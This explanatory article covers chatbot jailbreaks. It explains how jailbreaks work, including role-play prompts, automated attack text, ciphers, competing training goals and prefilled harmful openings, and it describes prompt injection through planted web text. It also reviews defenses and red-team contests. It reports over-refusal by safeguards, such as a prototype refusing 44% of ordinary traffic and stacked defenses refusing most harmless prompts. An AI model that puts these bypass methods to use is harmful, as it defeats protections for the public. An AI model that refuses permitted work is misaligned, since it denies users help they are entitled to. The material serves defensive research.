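# Jailbreaks of Chatbot Safeguards: How They Are Bypassed, How the Danger Is Assessed, and What Refusals Cost Researchers

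## What a jailbreak is and who attempts one

A jailbreak is input that makes a chatbot give help its developer meant it to refuse. The word comes from iPhone owners, who "jailbroke" their phones to add apps of their choice, and people began using it for chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Early jailbreakers often wanted trivial things. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, described ChatGPT declining to explain how to pick a lock. Developers have since focused their safeguards mostly on biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), an audit of commercial chatbots by the research organization FAR.AI.

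A safeguard is any measure that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous help. One kind is a refusal, in which the model declines to answer all or part of a request. Some safeguards are trained into the model. Others are separate from it, such as a classifier, a usually smaller model that labels messages or answers as harmful or harmless and can block them. Still others apply to the user's account. OpenAI, for example, warns, suspends or bans users who keep submitting prompts that violate its policies.

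### How a model learns to refuse

Refusals can fail in large part because of the order in which developers build a chat model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stages in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts. The first stage is pre-training, in which a developer feeds a neural network an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and has it predict each next piece. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the network's "weights", the strengths of the connections between its units. After weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, the developer has a base model, which holds a great deal of information and can plausibly continue almost any text. It is not yet a chatbot. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since the internet contains both.

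Post-training turns the base model into one that follows instructions. The developer trains it further on examples of good replies, then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's outputs and the developer rewards the kind they prefer. The same procedure produces refusals. If raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the refusal becomes the more likely output. But the procedure only changes which text the model tends to produce, and in which circumstances. It does not require the model to lose the chemistry it learned in pre-training. A request in a form that the refusal training did not cover may still elicit that knowledge, and a jailbreak is largely a search for such a form.

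One remedy is to keep dangerous text out of pre-training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers filtered out text about biological hazards. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous material through further training as models that had only had protective post-training. This is consistent with the view that refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. The drawback of filtering is that much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that has never read how a pathogen spreads is presumably less useful to people who make vaccines.

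This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who has the weights doesn't need clever prompts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they can also fine-tune the model, training it a little more on new data, to change what it will say with minimal cost and effort. Once the developer has published the weights, there is "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months. A refusal in a leading closed model therefore mostly delays access to a capability. Unless the developers of open models find a way to leave that capability out, it is likely to appear before long in a model whose refusals users can remove.

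### What counts as a jailbreak

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to something that the company blocks only out of caution and thinks very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only some specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards across most questions in a forbidden area. Testers look hardest for universal jailbreaks because, when causing harm takes several steps, a broad method is more likely to cover all of them.

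Prompt injection is easy to confuse with a jailbreak, but the user, who is the adversary in a jailbreak, may be innocent in prompt injection. The trouble comes from a third party's text, such as a web page, an email, or a résumé, which the model processes on the user's behalf and treats as an instruction or a trustworthy fact. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave Metz a harmless example from 2023. He added invented details about himself to his own web page, where human visitors would not notice them, and a day or two later he could get Microsoft's Bing chatbot to repeat one. The categories overlap because text that a third party plants can itself carry a jailbreak. Still, prompt injection usually works against the person using the chatbot, while any harm from a jailbreak usually falls on somebody outside the conversation.

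### Who is asking

Some of the people who try hardest to jailbreak chatbots do it for the companies that make them. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, either with its owner's permission or in the public interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of the US Congress, lists it as a common practice among developers. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that before it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

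Other testers come uninvited. GAO investigators covertly tested four popular chatbots in spring 2026. Campaigners at the Center for Countering Digital Hate put requests about planned violence to ten chatbots, as IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported, and journalists run similar tests for publication. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* reported that Meta secretly used fake accounts of minors to push rival chatbots toward risky answers. The article also cited company rules against such methods: OpenAI bars unsolicited safety testing, and Character.AI prohibits false personas.

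Hobbyists gave jailbreaking its name and many of its early methods. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, started a website in early 2023 where visitors could post jailbreaks and vote on them. He told Metz that getting a blocked answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. He had used jailbreaks to get directions for building weapons and to get better imitations of Hemingway. Riedl used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament, though the prediction was wrong. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society described such people as successors to the "phone phreaks" of the 1950s, who manipulated the telephone network partly for the pleasure of finding out how it worked.

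*Do Anything Now* (2023), a survey of jailbreak prompts circulating online, counted 803 accounts that created or shared them. Only 28 of those accounts kept at it for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) recruited inexperienced participants and found that they too could write jailbreaks that worked. Companies have long since replaced the models in these studies, so the results are poor evidence of how easily a beginner could jailbreak a current model. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) studied what attackers did and thought as they worked, while most early research sorted prompts by their wording or technique.

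Scientists and security workers are a less visible group with a more serious complaint. A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its own network, needs to develop working exploits and move from one compromised machine to the next. Anthropic acknowledges that these tasks are routine in the profession, but says it expects Fable 5 to block them until the company can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. If the tester rewords a request until the model complies, that is a jailbreak by the definition above, even with a signed contract, because the developer meant the model to refuse. If the refusal was the developer's mistake, the same rewording is only a clarification. Users have no reliable way to tell whether a refusal was intended.

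The last group is the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone actors used models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them in combat and daily operations, and states used them for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that AI companies' own security analyses indicate use by criminals and state-associated actors. But misuse does not always require a jailbreak. Much of what a criminal wants from a chatbot, such as a translation or tidier code, is help it gives anyone, so a record of misuse does not by itself show that a safeguard failed.

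One person can also have several motives. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) lists curiosity about blocked content, malice, security research and entertainment as reasons to write a jailbreak, and Albert's weapons and Hemingway requests would fall under at least two.

### Why the conversation seldom gives the person away

A developer would like a chatbot to answer the penetration tester and refuse the burglar, but both may type the same sentence. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) says the basic reason misuse is possible is that generative AI cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one. In cybersecurity, Anthropic writes, legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization, and neither fact is in the request. A user can claim to be a doctor or a licensed tester, but an impostor can easily type the same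 claim.

Testing makes it even harder to tell users' intentions from their conversations, because a good test imitates a real user. The more closely the conversations of GAO's investigators resembled those of someone planning an attack, the more useful they were, and Meta's fake teenagers had to pass for real ones. Malicious users, meanwhile, try to sound like professionals. A hobbyist who wants weapon instructions as a trophy will produce much the same transcript as someone who wants the weapon.

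Evidence from outside the single exchange, such as a verified identity or the pattern of an account's requests over weeks, does help to tell honest users from dishonest ones. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and shut them down, and concedes that the policy has hurt it somewhat with customers. Where a system has only the words to go on, someone has to decide how suspicious they must be before it refuses, and in practice any threshold turns away some honest people and lets through some dishonest ones.

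### From role-play prompts to export controls

The best-known early jailbreak, "Do Anything Now", was a role-play prompt from the first months of ChatGPT. Hobbyists shared it and its many successors on Reddit. The paper *Do Anything Now* found that from September 2023 about three-quarters of new jailbreak prompts appeared on websites that collect prompts. OpenAI was fairly relaxed about jailbreaks. Its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and said the company was considering paying people to find weak spots. Developers have since trained their systems to resist "Do Anything Now", though GAO noted in December 2025 that role-play could still work when combined with other techniques. Automation was the more consequential development of 2023. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that a computer could search for attack text, and that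 text found on one model often worked on others. In 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack, and pointed to the classifiers Anthropic had described that January as the relevant work (Willison 2026).

By late 2025, safeguards had improved but were still far from reliable. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

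In June 2026 a jailbreak became a matter of national security. On June 9 Anthropic had released one underlying model in two versions: Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners in defensive security work, and Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, for everyone else. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either version. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all users. According to Anthropic, the department acted because of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

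Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak that exposed only routine defensive work. It tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. It argued that if governments recalled products over findings of this size, no company could release a new model. The government's side is harder to weigh because most of what outsiders know of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, and the government had not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish", while Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as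 a munition in its publicity. Officials lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but, as the company admits, also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Fable 5 was by then among the better-defended models. In mid-July Timm and colleagues tried a set of widely available techniques on four companies' flagship models. They found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, and someone refused by one chatbot can try another. In November GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that its investigators had got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested covertly that spring.

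## The layers of protection between a request and an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. Several safeguards stand between that request and an answer, some of them applied before the user typed anything. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, divide defenses into six stages: training the model, screening the input, altering the input (by adding a safety reminder, for instance), intervening inside the model as it runs, revising the output, and screening the output. Companies choose different combinations of these and keep some details secret. OpenAI and Anthropic also act against accounts. A layer is worth adding if it catches something the others miss, but each one adds delay, uses computing power or blocks some honest requests.

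### Before the request arrives

The earliest way to prevent a dangerous answer is to filter the pre-training data and drop documents on hazardous subjects. The filter only keeps or drops documents and doesn't assess users. It runs once, before training, so it doesn't delay the response to the user with the chemistry question. The lasting drawback is that removing dangerous text also removes dual-use knowledge, which in this case would include a good deal of ordinary chemistry. The filter also doesn't cover text that reaches the model after training, so the model can still use a technical paper that the user pastes in or the chatbot finds on the web.

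Much of the protection therefore depends on refusal training. The model's refusals are based on the whole conversation, and it generates them as it does any other text, so this layer adds almost no delay or computation.

The training follows a written policy that defines which answers to reward. OpenAI sorts safety-related prompts into categories such as privacy and illicit wrongdoing, and writes a specification of safe and unsafe output for each. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how a model learns these rules. The developers attach the specification to a prompt, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. Another model judges the answers and discards the unsafe ones. The developers then train on the remaining examples with the specification removed from the prompts, so that the model learns to apply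 the policy without seeing it. OpenAI calls this method deliberative alignment and used it for its o1 and o3 models.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

o3 was still trained either to answer or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues show how brittle this was with two requests for the same information about pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the neutrally phrased request and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although answering either would have been equally dangerous.

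OpenAI introduced an alternative, the "safe completion", with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model learns to answer harmless requests directly and to give general guidance without operational detail on subjects that are restricted but not forbidden. If it can't safely help even in part, it learns to decline, briefly say why, and suggest something else. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior, which is now based on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm rather than whether the request sought, or too closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing. A user who openly states a wish to hurt someone still gets a refusal, even for information that the policy would otherwise allow.

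Reinforcement learning then refines the behavior. One reward model scores how far a response complies with the policy, from 0 to 1, and another scores how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. A complete purification recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explained why the law restricts the chemical and how licensed laboratories obtain it might score 1 and 0.6, and would beat both. (The scores are invented for illustration.) The multiplication matters. If the developers had added the scores, a dangerous answer could have made up in helpfulness what it lost in safety.

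To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to safe completions alone. Unsafe answers also became milder. On prompts about biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

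Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but this result deserves less weight because a flat refusal gets the lowest possible mark, so almost any civil explanation would have scored higher. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the drop came mostly from minor failures.

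*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers

All of this leaves the decision to the model under attack. A separate classifier gives the attacker another system to defeat. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, which Anthropic designed to guard against universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

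The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry (permitted) and purifying restricted chemicals (forbidden). Anthropic gives the list to a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and has it write requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a third model invents new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless requests collected from contractors and trains the classifiers on the whole set. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without them a classifier tends to treat any mention of chemistry as a threat.

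One classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers, and another reads the answer as the model produces it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. This lets users read a harmless answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end. But the system can't take back a stop, so a single false spike in the estimate ends the answer. The developers therefore begin training by counting each token's estimate separately, which makes learning stable, and gradually shift to counting the highest estimate so far.

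Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them were active, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. One had seemed to, until Anthropic found that a software error was letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered.

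Willison was disappointed that the contest sought only a universal jailbreak, since one that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. The results partly support his complaint. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, though Sharma and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to weaknesses in the grading. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which is too much for a product any company could sell, and a system that refuses so many requests ought to be hard to break.

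The classifiers reduced harmful answers much more than refusal training did. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from the contest on different configurations. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the attackers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training lowered the rate only to 14%. The input classifier cut it to 2%, and the output classifier to 0.5%.

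A more practical version used a smaller model as the classifier and a longer list of permitted content. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That refusal figure is for classifiers covering only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader list, the improved method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%.

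In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of its classifiers online for anyone to attack, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the challenge, later reported that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. The company paid the four a total of $55,000. It pointed out that an automatic grader had told contestants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. It also noted that it had left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Both points are fair, but the challenge lasted only a week, and a determined attacker could take months. Anthropic's *Testing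 our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced in May 2025 that an invitation-only bounty would continue testing the classifiers, now on Claude Opus 4.

### The 2026 successor

In the 2025 design, the output classifier read the answer without the question, so a harmful answer in disguised terms could seem harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, they arranged classifiers in a cascade. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can be highly sensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check, not a refusal.

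The largest saving came from a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity in place of its text. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. They average the probe's score over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't cut off an answer.

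In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a bypass as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

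| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

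The best-supported of these results is the reduction in computing, more than fortyfold compared with the exchange classifier. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but its own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement can't be due to the new architecture. The new design is probably more robust too, but this is less certain. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious bypasses, so finding only one could be luck.

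Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Bounty participants also found none for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts working outside the bounty succeeded with automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that yields no universal jailbreak is therefore evidence about what its participants could do in the time they had, and a better-equipped attacker may do more.

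### Where the threshold goes

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers' threshold so that they also flag a band of harmless requests, which it calls the "safety margin." It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at cyberattacks. The newer safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

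When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a question, the system hands it to a less capable model instead of refusing to answer, and that model may still give a useful answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut these handovers by about 85% in testing, mostly on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. The size of the cut suggests that many of the earlier flags were unnecessary, and working scientists had also complained about them.

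### Other detectors inside the model

Probes have attracted other developers for the same reason. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work on using them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It found that probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones, a serious defect in a product where users paste in whole codebases.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) designed a probe to handle long sessions with Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI. The probe carries a running memory from one token to the next, so each score reflects what came before. They also labeled each chunk of a training conversation separately, whereas earlier work often gave the whole conversation one label, harmful or harmless. This was meant to make the score rise at a harmful request, fall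 if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later begins to help.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Both detectors were set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. With one extra processor to run it, the probe slowed the system's output by 0.6%. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Those attackers were not trying to evade this probe, however, and attackers who were might succeed more often.

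A detector can also trigger a change in the model's computation. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* that jailbreak prompts leave recognizable patterns in the activations of several open models. They then had a small model skip the internal layers where the pattern was strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left behavior intact on 94% of harmless prompts. The model's refusal training had been removed, so ordinary refusals did not cause the effect. Even so, disrupting responses to 6% of harmless prompts would be far too much for a commercial chatbot.

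### Conversations and accounts

A user who fails to get the purification instructions can rephrase the question and try again. Each attempt may look innocent, but someone who reviews the account sees the whole series. Anthropic says it could monitor traffic for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, investigate them more closely, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. The public challenge did not include this response. Sanctions include OpenAI's warnings, suspensions and bans, as well as stricter filters on flagged accounts. Luo and Han mention these filters as one reason they avoided the most advanced commercial models in their tests. An account that had already broken the rules could have given different results from a new one.

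Review after the fact doesn't delay the answer, but the user may already have the instructions by the time the review happens. It also requires the company to keep and read conversations, which reduces privacy. Mistakes are more serious too, because a chemist whose account is wrongly banned loses the tool, not just the few minutes that a wrongly blocked question might take. And a banned user may be able to open another account or switch to an open-weight model, which can be run without one.

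### When layers fail together

Stacking safeguards can reduce the share of attacks that get through. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same prompt:

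P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

P is the chance that both layers fail, p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If ρ is 0, P is the product of the two miss rates. If both layers miss 10% and ρ is 0.5, the combined miss rate is 5.5%, more than five times the 1% expected if their failures were independent. If ρ is 1, they fail on exactly the same prompts and the second layer adds no protection.

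Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the scores of Anthropic's probe were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, probably because activations carry information that the text alone does not. The lower correlation helped when classifiers were combined. The probe and one small text classifier worked better together than two text classifiers did, even though the two text classifiers used more compute.

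Luo and Han tested 15 defenses, alone and in combination. Two output filters, Llama Guard and WildGuard, reduced successful attacks by 67% and 71% on their own. Together they achieved a reduction of 84%, compared with the 90% or so expected if they failed independently. All four output filters tested achieved 88% together, compared with an expected 97% or so. These predictions are rough because the published percentages are averages over five attacks, but the shortfall grows as more similar filters are added.

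Combining defenses from different stages worked better. Six defenses covering the input, the prompt and the output together cut successful attacks by 97.4%, but they added about two seconds to each response and lowered the measured quality of ordinary answers by 9%. On two newer models, they also wrongly rejected about 8% of harmless prompts written to sound risky. A pair of lightweight input filters cut attacks by 86.7% with no measurable delay and rejected only 1.2% of those prompts on the newer models.

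The attacks in that study were not aimed at the defenses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed let the attacker adapt to each safeguard, the defenses did much worse. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an old and weakly protected open model on which their attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard classifier brought this down to 3%. Five of the other six made no clear difference, including a probe that ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time but blocked none of the optimized attacks. All seven together let through 2%, so nearly all of the protection came from the guard classifier. The guard was weaker against a different kind of attack, which got past it 19% of the time.

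The test of stacking was more informative with the guard removed. Given which requests had got past each of the six remaining safeguards separately, the stack was expected to let through 47% of attacks. It let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best single safeguard, so stacking helped less than half as much as expected. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that any two safeguards shared a particular flaw. Much of the overlap in what the safeguards missed arose because some harmful requests are easy to get answered whatever the defense.

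False refusals were the larger surprise. Vicuna alone refused 8% of a set of harmless prompts. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. Combined, the safeguards refused 83%, and they refused 398 of 400 prompts in another harmless set. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the instructions that the model received, which led to refusals that no single safeguard had produced. Both sets consisted of prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, and the model is years out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but developers should worry about the interaction between layers.

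How the layers connect also affects which requests get blocked. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, any one safeguard could block an answer, so both attacks and legitimate requests had to get past all of them. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can't block anything until the classifier has also checked it. This keeps false alarms down, but an attack that gets past the probe never reaches the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore made the probe very sensitive. It passed about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the classifier, roughly a hundred times the share that the system refused.

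## Why the safeguards fail

Companies add classifiers and account checks to their models partly because refusal training alone often fails. The best-known explanation, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), traces early jailbreaks to two flaws in how developers train chat models.

### Two flaws in the training

One flaw is that a chat model's training goals can conflict. The model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests, and these goals are compatible in most conversations. A jailbreak can make them conflict by adding harmless-looking instructions that the model can hardly follow while refusing. Because training also penalizes the model for ignoring harmless instructions, it sometimes answers the dangerous request instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the added instructions. When they reversed one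 set so that it no longer discouraged refusal, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers to their test questions.

The other flaw is that refusal training covers fewer kinds of input than a model can interpret. A large model picks up rare languages, ciphers and odd formats during pre-training, and can follow instructions written in them. Refusal training uses far less text, most of it presumably in ordinary prose. A model may therefore interpret a disguised request correctly and answer it, because its refusal training included nothing similar.

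Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on these two ideas against GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The attacks worked on all 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, and on more than 96% of the requests overall. Both models are long obsolete, and the test counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not.

The argument about scale has held up better. A larger model trained in the same way still has competing goals, and it understands more kinds of input, so the gap between what it can read and what it has learned to refuse may widen. Wei and colleagues concluded that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. For example, a small classifier that can't read a cipher can't flag a request written in one. Probes like Anthropic's may be appealing partly because they should have access to much of what the model has understood.

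Developers add known disguises to the refusal training. But *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can still work in combination, because the combination is further from anything in its training. This fits GAO's remark that role-play could still succeed alongside other techniques. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that an attacker needs to find only one way through, and that research on defenses lags well behind research on attacks. Retraining is also expensive, and developers have to repeat it for every model.

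### Refusals that rest on the opening words

Refusal training can also be shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology.

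They then tested the base version, which had no refusal training and gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they started its answers with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from internet text that a refusal is seldom followed by compliance. Refusal training can therefore look successful after teaching the model little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

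To find out whether it had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the refusal-trained model assigns to x as the next token, q(x) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the two models assign the same probabilities, D is 0. The researchers measured D at each point along a set of harmful answers. D was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the refusal-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

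Safeguards can fail once a model has begun a harmful answer, because its training includes few examples of stopping partway. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start explaining how to build a bomb and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers that the model itself produces. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, the model gets little training on how to continue from a different beginning.

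Qi and colleagues added the missing training examples, in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. This extended the effect of the training further into the answer and made several common attacks less successful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the markers that normally open a chatbot's turn carry a strong internal signal of whether the content is harmful. Inserting them partway through an answer brings that signal out again, and more clearly the further the answer has gone. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense. It proposes keeping the early decision but replacing the stock refusal with an assessment followed by an explicit verdict, which then controls the rest of the response.

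The evidence so far suggests that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, still have this problem. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models and trained a probe on the activations at the first token of thinking. The probe predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances) whether the model would eventually refuse. After the first fifth of the thinking, the outcome rarely changed. Switching the thinking on or off left the usual outcome the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, and none of the four models had both fewer harmful answers and less over-refusal (the refusal of legitimate requests) with thinking on. Existing fixes mostly made the models refuse harmful and legitimate requests alike more often.

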